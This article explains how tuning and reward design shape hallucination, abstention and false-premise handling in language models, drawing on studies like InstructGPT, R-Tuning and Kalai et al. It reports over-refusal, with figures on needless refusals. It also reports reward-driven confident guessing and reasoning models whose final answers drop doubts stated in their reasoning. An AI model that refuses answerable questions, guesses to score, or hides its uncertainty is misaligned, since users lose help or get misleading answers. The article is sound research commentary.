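In its announcement of ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) compared two models' responses to a prompt much like the 1492 question. The user asked about when Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT, the older model, replied that Columbus had come that year and "was very excited to be here". ChatGPT replied that Columbus died in 1506, so he could not have come in 2015. It then described what might have surprised him if he had.

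ChatGPT rejected the premise by using a date it had learned, which GPT-3 did not do when Lacker asked about presidents before 1789. But OpenAI had also tuned InstructGPT, with the same methods it later used for ChatGPT. ChatGPT started from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series and trained on additional conversations in which people wrote both sides. OpenAI doesn't report which change made the difference, and a company announcing a product will naturally choose a flattering example. InstructGPT's reply shows that a model can accept an obviously false premise even after the whole tuning process.

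### Written examples and human ratings

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the process for InstructGPT in three steps:

1. **Supervised tuning:** a team of about 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 trained on these examples with the usual next-token loss. There were about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Reward model:** for another set of prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each response a number that reflects how much people would like it.
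3. **Reinforcement learning:** the tuned model wrote its own responses, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely.

The reward model learns from pairs of responses. It converts the gap between two rewards into the probability that a contractor would prefer response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If one answer's reward is two points higher than another's, for example, the formula gives an 88% probability that a contractor will prefer it. Training adjusts the rewards so that the formula gives high probabilities to the choices the contractors made. Reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings weren't used in training. Contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

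Reinforcement learning then maximizes the reward minus a penalty:

reward − β × ln(probability of the response now ÷ its probability after step 1)

The penalty, whose size depends on β, keeps the model close to what it learned from the written examples. Without it, the model could drift toward odd responses that happen to score well.

Supervised tuning can change the 1492 answer if the examples include questions with false premises, followed by corrections. "There was no president" then becomes a more likely continuation of such questions. Because this training only demonstrates good answers, it lowers the probability of "Columbus" indirectly, since probabilities must sum to one.

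Reinforcement learning acts on the model's own mistakes. If the model writes that Columbus was president and the reward model gives this a low score, training makes that answer less likely. But reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces. In the toy model, "There was none" had a probability of 0.03%, so it would come up about once in 3,400 attempts. Supervised tuning therefore has to make corrections reasonably common before reinforcement learning can do much to encourage them.

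The ratings also have to be right. Any contractor would catch the mistake about Columbus, but a confident false answer about an obscure governor might easily get a better rating than an honest "I don't know". OpenAI acknowledged this problem when it announced ChatGPT, writing that during reinforcement learning "there's currently no source of truth".

### What InstructGPT gained

InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% versus 41%) on tasks where a response should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries. On TruthfulQA, the test built around common myths, it gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, according to the InstructGPT paper's introduction, though the improvement is described as small but significant in the results section. The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse on that test than a GPT-3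 of the same size.

InstructGPT still made mistakes on questions with false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it produced several theories, including one from "some experts" that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The answer included a caveat that no hard evidence supports any of the theories, but no statement that people shouldn't eat socks. The developers suspected that the training prompts contained too few false premises for the model to learn how to handle them. They expected a large improvement if people deliberately looked for prompts that made the model fail and added them to its training. Later results on FalseQA, where a few hundred examples helped a lot, suggest they were right.

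InstructGPT could also be too cautious. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed the factors involved. The developers had told contractors to reward humility, and they think the reward model learned a general preference for hedging.

### Why a general push toward declining fails

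The toy model of the 1492 question shows how a preference like that can backfire. Suppose tuning adds ten points to "There was none" for every question about who held an office. Columbus still has eight points, Washington six and Ferdinand four.

| Question | Correct or leading name | Its score | Its probability | Probability of "There was none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President in 1492 | Columbus (wrong) | 8 | 11.7% | 86.5% |
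| President in 1801 | Thomas Jefferson | 12 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| A real but rarely mentioned office-holder | The right name | 9 | 26.9% | 73.1% |

(The last two rows leave out other names, which would make little difference.)

The extra points fix the 1492 answer, and the model still names Jefferson correctly. But it now rejects the question about the lesser-known official 73% of the time, even though it named the right person almost every time before tuning. This is called over-refusal. OpenAI reported the same effect in ChatGPT, where training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

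With a smaller bonus of 8.5 points, the model would answer all three questions correctly more often than not, but it would give the correction for 1492 only 59% of the time and the obscure official's name only 62% of the time. If some other false association scored higher than a true but rare fact, no fixed bonus could make the model favor the right answer to both questions.

The bonus therefore has to depend on the question. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that become more active for unfamiliar names. But the bonus should favor "I don't know" when the model lacks the fact, and "There was no president" when the model has facts that contradict the question. A model that learned only to recognize missing facts might still answer "Columbus".

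### Examples that teach guessing

A training set with no mistakes can still teach a model to make things up, as John Schulman argued in a public lecture at Berkeley in April 2023. Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful* describes him as the lead developer of ChatGPT. The Decoder, a technology news site, recounts an example in which a contractor who has seen the spin-off film about Han Solo gives its title as "Solo". If the model never learned about the film, it can't connect this answer with anything it knows. It can instead learn to give a plausible title when asked about an unfamiliar film.

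Conversely, if the contractor doesn't know the film and writes "I don't know", a model that does know it learns to withhold facts. The best example answer depends on what the model has learned, which the writer usually can't see.

Leo Gao had made a more general version of the argument in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). People often act on information that a model imitating them doesn't have. Let x be what a person writes and h the hidden information behind it. A model that sees only the writing learns

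P(x) = Σ P(x | h) × P(h)

where the sum covers every possible h. Producing text from this formula is equivalent to guessing h at random, according to how likely each value seems, and then writing as if the guess were an observation. A biographer looks up a birthday and states it plainly. The imitating model picks a date and states it just as plainly. Pretraining has this problem as well, and Gao considered it a cause of GPT-2's and GPT-3's inventions.

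In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, using short questions such as who founded a company or where a place is. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they asked each one with ten different prompts and collected 170 answers to each. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct, and 36% of the facts were unknown. They then tuned the model on sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

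The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. When its test score peaked, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, which so far had done almost no harm. With further training, it learned the unknown facts too and its score fell. The researchers summed up the pattern in a formula that fit their results well:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the fraction of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and U is the corresponding fraction for unknown facts.

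The model also got worse at questions the base model had reliably answered. Its accuracy on them fell from 95.6% at the best point in training to 55.8% after 50 passes through a training set of only unknown facts. Long training alone can't explain the drop, because a model trained just as long on well-known facts went only from 98.7% to 98.4%. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the training set, as Schulman's argument predicts if the model was learning a habit of answering without knowing.

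Gekhman's team then replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". For a training set that was half known and half unknown, the results at the best point in training were as follows:

| Training answers for unknown facts | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
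| "I don't know" | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |

The model gave about seven fewer correct answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The study used only one model and short answers, but others soon applied its practical lesson. Gekhman and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 chose tuning examples to match what the model had learned in pretraining.

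Later research has added possible explanations of how the errors spread. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that training a model on a new fact makes the names in the answer more likely even in unrelated contexts, which is another kind of association error. It also cites a 2024 finding that when a tuned model can't answer a question, it imitates the responses it was trained to give to questions whose answers it didn't know. It therefore produces either a confident name or "I don't know", depending on which of these it was trained to give.

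### Fitting the examples to the model

One remedy is to test which questions a model answers correctly before writing its training examples. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked base models every question in a training set and compared the responses with the correct answers. They kept the correct answer in every training example, but added "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. After tuning, the model answers a question and then adds one of these two phrases. The researchers treated "unsure" as a refusal.

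The score measured how well a model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with 100 as the maximum. On multiple-choice questions in subjects outside the training set, LLaMA-13B scored 77.4 with this method and 67.4 with ordinary tuning. But on another set of unfamiliar questions, LLaMA-7B scored lower with the method (74.6) than without it (78.1).

The most relevant results are for FalseQA, the collection of questions with obviously false premises. These are the percentages of questions that each model refused:

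| Model | Base | Ordinary tuning | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 10.0% | 2.1% | 87.3% |
| LLaMA-7B | 8.9% | 18.4% | 96.6% |
| LLaMA-13B | 24.1% | 6.0% | 95.9% |

Ordinary tuning made two of the three models less likely to refuse, even though the prompt allowed them to. R-Tuning's refusal rates were high, but refusing was the right response to every question in this test, so a model that was unsure about everything would have scored 100%. The paper's main accuracy results also cover only the questions a model was willing to answer, so they don't show how many it declined but would have answered correctly. An R-tuned model could respond to the 1492 question with "Christopher Columbus. I am unsure," which is better than the name alone but doesn't correct the mistake in the question.

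Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, measured the cost more directly. They started with Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta had already tuned, and sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions. They then compared several ways of turning these samples into training examples:

- **Threshold:** if at least one of the ten answers was correct, the example used a correct answer. Otherwise it used an apology for not being able to answer.
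- **Stated confidence:** this used the same threshold, but the correct answers began with a statement of confidence. If nine of ten answers to "Who was the first president of the USA?" were correct, for instance, the example could begin by saying that the model is about 90% confident.
- **All samples:** each of the ten answers became an example, with an apology in place of every wrong one. A question the model got right nine times out of ten thus produced nine answers and one apology.

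Yang and colleagues counted two kinds of refusal: justified ones, on questions the model didn't answer correctly before or after the training, and needless ones, on questions it used to answer correctly.

| Method | Justified refusals | Needless refusals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| A prompt that permits refusals | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Threshold | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
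| Stated confidence (in words) | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| All samples | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The threshold and stated-confidence methods beat the prompt on every measure, so the training did more than make the model decline more often overall. But every method still made mistakes. The one that best detected questions the model couldn't answer still gave wrong answers to about a third of them, and it declined about one in six questions that the model used to get right. On questions from another collection, its rate of needless refusals rose to 24.4%.

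The study also supports Schulman's argument. Yang and colleagues trained the model on the true answers to all 8,000 questions, including about a quarter that it could hardly have known. Its accuracy on another set of questions, which it had originally answered correctly, fell to 87.7%. With the other methods, accuracy on that set stayed above 95%.

Yang's group and Zhang's group both report that such training carries over, at least in part, to new kinds of questions. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024), however, reports that supervised training for honesty often generalized poorly in its experiments, and proposes reinforcement learning with feedback on the model's knowledge instead. The rise in needless refusals from 15.9% to 24.4% suggests that both findings are partly right, since the model still declined most of the questions it couldn't answer but became worse at distinguishing them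 from those it could.

### Rewarding fewer false claims

Refusing to write a long answer because one fact in it is doubtful would be wasteful. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) instead trained models to leave out false claims. They had a model write several biographies of the same person, used GPT-3.5 to split each into separate claims, and gave each biography a truthfulness score. Of any two biographies, they treated the higher-scoring one as the preferred response.

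They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model. It applies the same preference formula as above, but replaces the reward of a response with

β × ln(probability of the response now ÷ its probability before this training)

Raising the preferred biography's probability relative to the other's therefore raises its "reward" directly.

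Tian and colleagues scored the claims in two ways. The first checked them against Wikipedia. The second turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and used the share of answers that matched the most common one as the score. The second method needs no outside source because it assumes that an answer the model gives consistently is probably true.

For Llama 2 7B, the average numbers of correct and incorrect facts in a biography were:

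| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| Meta's chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 |
| Preferences based on Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 |
| Preferences based on the model's confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 |

Compared with supervised tuning, checking against Wikipedia increased the number of correct facts and removed more than half of the errors. The confidence version removed about as many errors but also lost some correct facts. This loss was larger with the older Llama 1, where the number of correct facts fell from 13.8 to 10.6. Human fact-checkers rated 84.6% of the facts in biographies from the Wikipedia version of Llama 1 as accurate, up from 58.2%.

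However, a model's confidence does not reliably reveal errors of association. A model that gave "Columbus" the same probability as the original toy model did would repeat his name in about 17 of 20 answers, and the method would rate the claim as well supported.

Tuning on human preferences can also reduce a model's accuracy, because people sometimes prefer the less accurate of two responses. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) addresses this problem with F-DPO, an extension of direct preference optimization (DPO). F-DPO labels each response as factual or not and uses the labels to correct the preference pairs, so developers can reuse existing human ratings without scoring every claim separately.

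### New knowledge or better use of old knowledge

The usual account, given in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, part of Lambert's course on tuning, is that pretraining builds a model's knowledge of the world and instruction tuning teaches it to answer questions. Most of the evidence fits this account. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, tuning never raised accuracy on unknown test questions above 3.2%. The FalseQA results and the signals for unknown names in Gemma 2's base versions are also consistent with it.

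Tuning changes more than the style of answers. PaLM 2-S eventually memorized every new fact in its training sets, although with serious drawbacks. The choice of examples also affected how well it used its existing knowledge. On facts that the base model got right with some prompts but not others, it scored 60.1% after tuning on facts it knew very well and 69.9% after tuning on other facts it knew only unreliably, apparently because the latter gave it practice at recalling uncertain facts.

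Tuning works well when a model only has to use facts it has already learned, and it has probably learned the dates needed for the 1492 question.

Tuning can make a model's probabilities a less reliable guide to how often its answers are right, as it did for GPT-4. In theory, rewarding correct answers is enough to cause this loss of calibration. Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and these figures match how often each is right. If it samples answers in those proportions, it will be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If it always gives the first answer, it will be right 70% of the time and earn more reward. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the first answer's probability toward 100%, even though the model has learned nothing new about which answer is true.

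Gao argued that reinforcement learning should improve calibration, since a model earns less reward when it is too confident or not confident enough. That holds if the reward penalizes confident errors, but not if it counts only correct answers. Zhang, Diao and colleagues tried a version of R-Tuning that marks a training example as "unsure" when the model's repeated answers to it vary a lot. The resulting models were better calibrated than ordinarily tuned models whose confidence the researchers measured by asking each test question ten times. The models were small and their training was supervised, so the result doesn't show that the approach would have preserved GPT-4's calibration during reinforcement learning.

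## Why tuned models still give confident wrong answers

Training can teach a model to decline questions it can't answer, as the experiments with Llama 2 Chat showed. But most of the tests developers use to compare models treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a model that declines more often tends to score lower. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that pretraining produces false answers, and that they survive tuning partly because developers use these tests to choose models.

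### Tests that reward guessing

A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. If a model's guess is right with probability p, guessing scores p points on average, and "I don't know" scores zero. Even guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores slightly more on average than declining to answer.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions in many subjects). Nine give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, has language models rate responses to real requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer.

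OpenAI's announcement of the paper compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a collection of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows here are calculated from its figures and show how many points each model would earn per 100 questions if errors cost something:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points if an error costs 1 | −4 | −51 |
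| Points if an error costs 3 | −56 | −201 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and o4-mini again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*. With no instructions about scoring, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. When the prompt told it never to decline, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. It answered about 62 more questions out of every 100 but got only about six more right, so it had apparently been declining mostly questions it would have got wrong. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than o4-mini, which got 20.2% right.

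OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Their influence is indirect, because developers use the scores to choose training data, methods and models for release. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a survey of benchmarks and an argument about incentives. Kalai and colleagues did not test whether changing the scoring would lead a developer to produce a model that guesses less.

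### A stated penalty for errors

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and put the scoring rule in the prompt. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is zero when p equals t and positive only when p is higher. At a threshold of 75%, for example, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or three points. (The 2025 paper gives it as two, but that contradicts its own formula.) These are the average points for an answer at three levels of confidence:

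| Threshold | Penalty | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Some exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also want the prompt to state the penalty, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. They want the main benchmarks to adopt such rules, because one more hallucination test would have little effect while many other tests reward guessing.

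A 75% probability threshold would have withheld all eight answers marked wrong among GPT-2's 30 most confident, since the highest probability among those eight was 70.6%. It would also have withheld right answers such as Sun Tzu, at 59.6%.

A threshold is less useful when a false association is strong. In the toy model of the 1492 question, Columbus had a probability of 87%, so a program with a 75% threshold would give that answer. A program with a 90% threshold would withhold the name, but "I don't know" is still a worse response than "There was no president", which would earn the full point.

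### How leading models scored

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026. They used default settings, and the setup they describe includes no web search. They also tried a simple check in which a model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, it declines. The published scores imply these results without a stated penalty, give or take a point or two:

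| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly and almost never declined to answer. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions, yet about 45% of the answers it gave were wrong. SimpleQA asks about obscure details, such as the years in which Santa Anna was vice president, so error rates in everyday use should be much lower. Newer versions of all four models have since come out.

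The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved the score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, however, the score improved partly because Kalai and colleagues changed the procedure to have the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining.

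Like other methods that rely on a model's consistency, this check can miss errors of association, because the model may give the same wrong answer twice.

All four models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. At penalties of three and nine points, each model scored below zero without the check, so it would have done better by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model might learn to answer cautiously when the prompt states a scoring rule but keep guessing in ordinary conversation. Their three categories also leave out useful responses in between, such as a guess with a warning or an answer that omits a doubtful detail.

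Developers had partly adopted this kind of scoring by early 2026. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (its report of the model's test results) uses a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. That rule still rewards any guess that is more likely to be right than wrong. By contrast, they say, Google's announcement of Gemini 3 used plain accuracy as its headline figure for SimpleQA.

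### Small models and the wording of the rule

A model that declines more often when the prompt contains a threshold may be reacting to the mention of declining rather than to the threshold itself. Moon (2026) separated these two effects in small open models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The main test covered OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, each at three stages of tuning, with model sizes from three to eight billion parameters.

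At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of trivia questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models decline more often, but the share they declined fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

Moon then gave each model its own earlier answer, along with the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain, so the model did not have to estimate its own accuracy. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it. So besides lacking a good estimate of their own accuracy, these models mostly failed to apply the threshold even when they were given one. Larger models did better, and Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on a shorter version of the test, but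 its decisions about its own answers still hardly changed with the threshold.

An outside program can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its answer was right, used questions with known answers to convert the response into a calibrated probability, and withheld every answer below the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this let through answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. At 75%, it let through answers to 17%, and 82% of those were right. But when Moon calibrated the conversion on one trivia collection and used it on another with rarer subjects, the result at 75% was worse than never answering.

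*I-CALM* (2026) also puts payoffs in the prompt. According to Moon's summary, models responded far more to a reward for declining than to the size of the penalty for errors. Leading models probably adjust to payoffs better than small ones, since the leading models in the *Nature* paper did decline more at higher thresholds. But for all of these models, a high rate of declining is weak evidence that the model is taking into account how likely it is to be right.

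### Training on correct answers only

Reinforcement learning can reward guessing directly, whereas tests affect a model through developers' choices. Many reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are trained on math and programming problems whose answers a program can check. The usual reward is one for a correct answer and zero for anything else. "I don't know" never earns a reward, while a guess sometimes does, so training makes guessing more likely.

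When a question has no answer, such as who was president in 1492, no name can earn the reward, so the reward alone doesn't favor "Columbus" over "I don't know". But the training problems normally all have answers, and a model that learns to always give one may do the same with questions that have none.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition math problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable math problems before the training and 8% afterward.

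The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones. To create these, OpenAI's o3-mini altered ordinary problems, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. For the altered problems, only "I don't know" earned the reward. The results after each kind of training were:

| Model | Declined, unanswerable math | Declined, unanswerable factual questions | Correct, ordinary math |
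|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |

(The figure before each arrow is for correctness-only training, and the figure after it is for training that included unanswerable problems. The last column is for MATH-500, one of five tests of ordinary math.)

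In one of the altered problems, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem says that the list starts with 1, so the erased number must be 7. Without that detail, 7 and 37 both fit the average. The model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The model whose training included unanswerable problems listed the starting number and the length of the list as unknown and answered "I don't know."

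The results for factual questions are harder to interpret. After training only on math, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge. But the model may have learned to say "I don't know" to questions outside math, including ones it could have answered. Their tests can't rule this out because the ordinary questions were all math.

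Math accuracy also fell, from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and by three to ten points on a set of 40 competition problems, depending on the model. The smallest model hardly learned to decline to answer until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable.

### The same loss in larger models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for this problem in larger models. It combined 20 collections of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer directly. Some have false premises, including those from FalseQA. Others leave out necessary information, for example by asking how much of a drug to give a dog without stating its weight, which the prescribed dose depends on. A response counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty, asked for more information or pointed out the problem. Another model judged the responses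 and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary tuned models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. The drop occurred even in math and science, where reasoning had made s1.1 more accurate on answerable questions.

Rewards can't have directly caused that drop, because both reasoning models learned by imitating another model's written reasoning. Tülu 3 is better evidence because its developers published a version from each stage of tuning. Supervised tuning and preference training mostly improved abstention compared with the base model, except on questions with missing information. The last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, then made abstention worse.

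Versions of Llama 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Models that know more facts do not automatically get better at noticing when a question has no answer.

### Rewards for confidence and for declining

A simple way to change the incentive is to use the scoring rules above as rewards in training. If a right answer gets 1, declining gets 0 and an error gets −1, guessing has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

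Another option is to have the model state its confidence and include that in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), under the name RLCR. With c as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q as the stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. A model that states 70% earns 0.91 if it is right and −0.49 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.49. If it claims to be certain, it earns 1 or −1, for an average of 0.40. The best average reward for an answer with probability p of being right is p², so the model still does best by giving the answer it is most likely to get right.

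This kind of training compares the model's answers with correct ones, so it heavily penalizes a false association that the model repeats with high confidence. Methods that treat the model's own consistency as a measure of truth can miss that error. But the training helps only with questions like those in the training set. A model that was never trained on questions with false premises could remain 87% confident in "Columbus".

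Rewards of this general kind have had mixed results. Moon's review of earlier research mentions a case in which a model trained by reinforcement learning with an option to decline ended up always declining. In another, a single model that read the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it, while separate models, each trained for one penalty, did well.

Moon also tried ordinary supervised training, using trivia questions with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained OLMo 3 7B answered 31% of test questions at a threshold of 50%, but only 17% at the untrained threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds mostly fixed this, but the learned behavior was still fragile. At a threshold of 75%, the two-threshold version answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when the prompt also told it to keep its reply to a few words.

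### Reasoning before the answer

Written reasoning helps most with association errors in which the model has the facts it needs but doesn't use them. For example, writing down when the country was founded before answering the 1492 question makes "There was no president" a more likely continuation. Reasoning also helped GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro recall stored facts, and it cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors on Scientist QA by about three quarters.

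Reasoning before answering can't supply a fact that the model never learned, but it may help the model detect that the fact is missing. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-mini and o1-preview, two early reasoning models, declined to answer more questions than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o did, perhaps for this reason.

But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, declined to answer only 1% of the questions in the same collection, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%. All of these models reason before answering, so reasoning alone doesn't determine whether a model declines. Differences in training seem to matter more.

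Reasoning can also add errors. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, it answered ordinary questions more accurately but declined to answer unanswerable ones no more often, and sometimes less often. It often made up the missing information and then correctly solved the resulting problem. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to decline it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that counting doubts in the reasoning would catch more unanswerable questions but also flag more answerable ones. These false positives were a particular problem for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work.

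Both kinds of model also abstained more often, without many extra refusals, when given a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) describing when a model shouldn't answer directly. As with GPT-3 and "yo be real", this shows that the models could respond better than they did by default.

### Web search

Search can remove errors that come from a missing, outdated or wrongly learned fact. For example, it could correct GPT-J's answer that Google owns Bell Labs, since a page about Bell Labs would name the owner. Search should help much less with the car-wash question, where the model has already learned that the car has to be there.

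Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't change the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing useful, a model that earns points only for correct answers still scores higher by guessing. Mohsin and colleagues add that a system may rank the wrong passages highest or write an answer only loosely connected to what it found.

A chatbot that can search the web doesn't always do so. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a CJR article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes a case from January 2026. Hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT, whose training text ended in September 2024, replied, "That didn't happen." When the Tow Center asked the same question two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly.

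*Wired* said the wrong answers were expected from models with old training text. The Tow Center disagrees because the underlying model is unlikely to have changed in two days, and instead blames the automatic system that decides whether a question needs a search. Searching costs money and takes time, so chatbots don't do it for every question. The comparison is informal, and more news was available by the second test, but search could clearly correct the error.

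The chatbots made the reverse of the 1492 error by rejecting a true premise. Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, told *Wired* that the premise had no credible support and that such claims probably came from misinformation. Training a model to challenge false premises can thus lead it to confidently contradict people who are right, especially about recent events. Search reduces this risk only when the system uses it and finds the right pages. Even with search turned on, Gemini 3 Flash rejected about a quarter of true premises in the fact-checking test by Wang and colleagues.

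### Old habits or new incentives

Some researchers attribute many of these errors to the base model. On this view, tuning adds new behavior without fully removing the old, so a prompt that closely resembles pretraining text can bring back the continuation the model learned from it.

The usual example is a riddle about a boy and his father in a car crash. The father dies, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. When someone changes the riddle so that this answer no longer fits, a model may still give it, sometimes even after the change has come up in the conversation. The familiar version pulls the model toward the traditional answer, much as a short distance pulls it toward "walk" in the car-wash question.

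Other examples are less about facts. OpenAI's o3, while summarizing a Reddit discussion, wrote "Many of you", as though it were posting on the forum. A Claude model presented itself as a physical person despite instructions to the contrary. Both are natural in human writing, so a base model would often produce them.

Base-model behavior is sometimes better. Chat models are bad at choosing a random number from one to ten because they strongly favor a few numbers. The same models do better when they continue a long list of random digits, like those in their training text.

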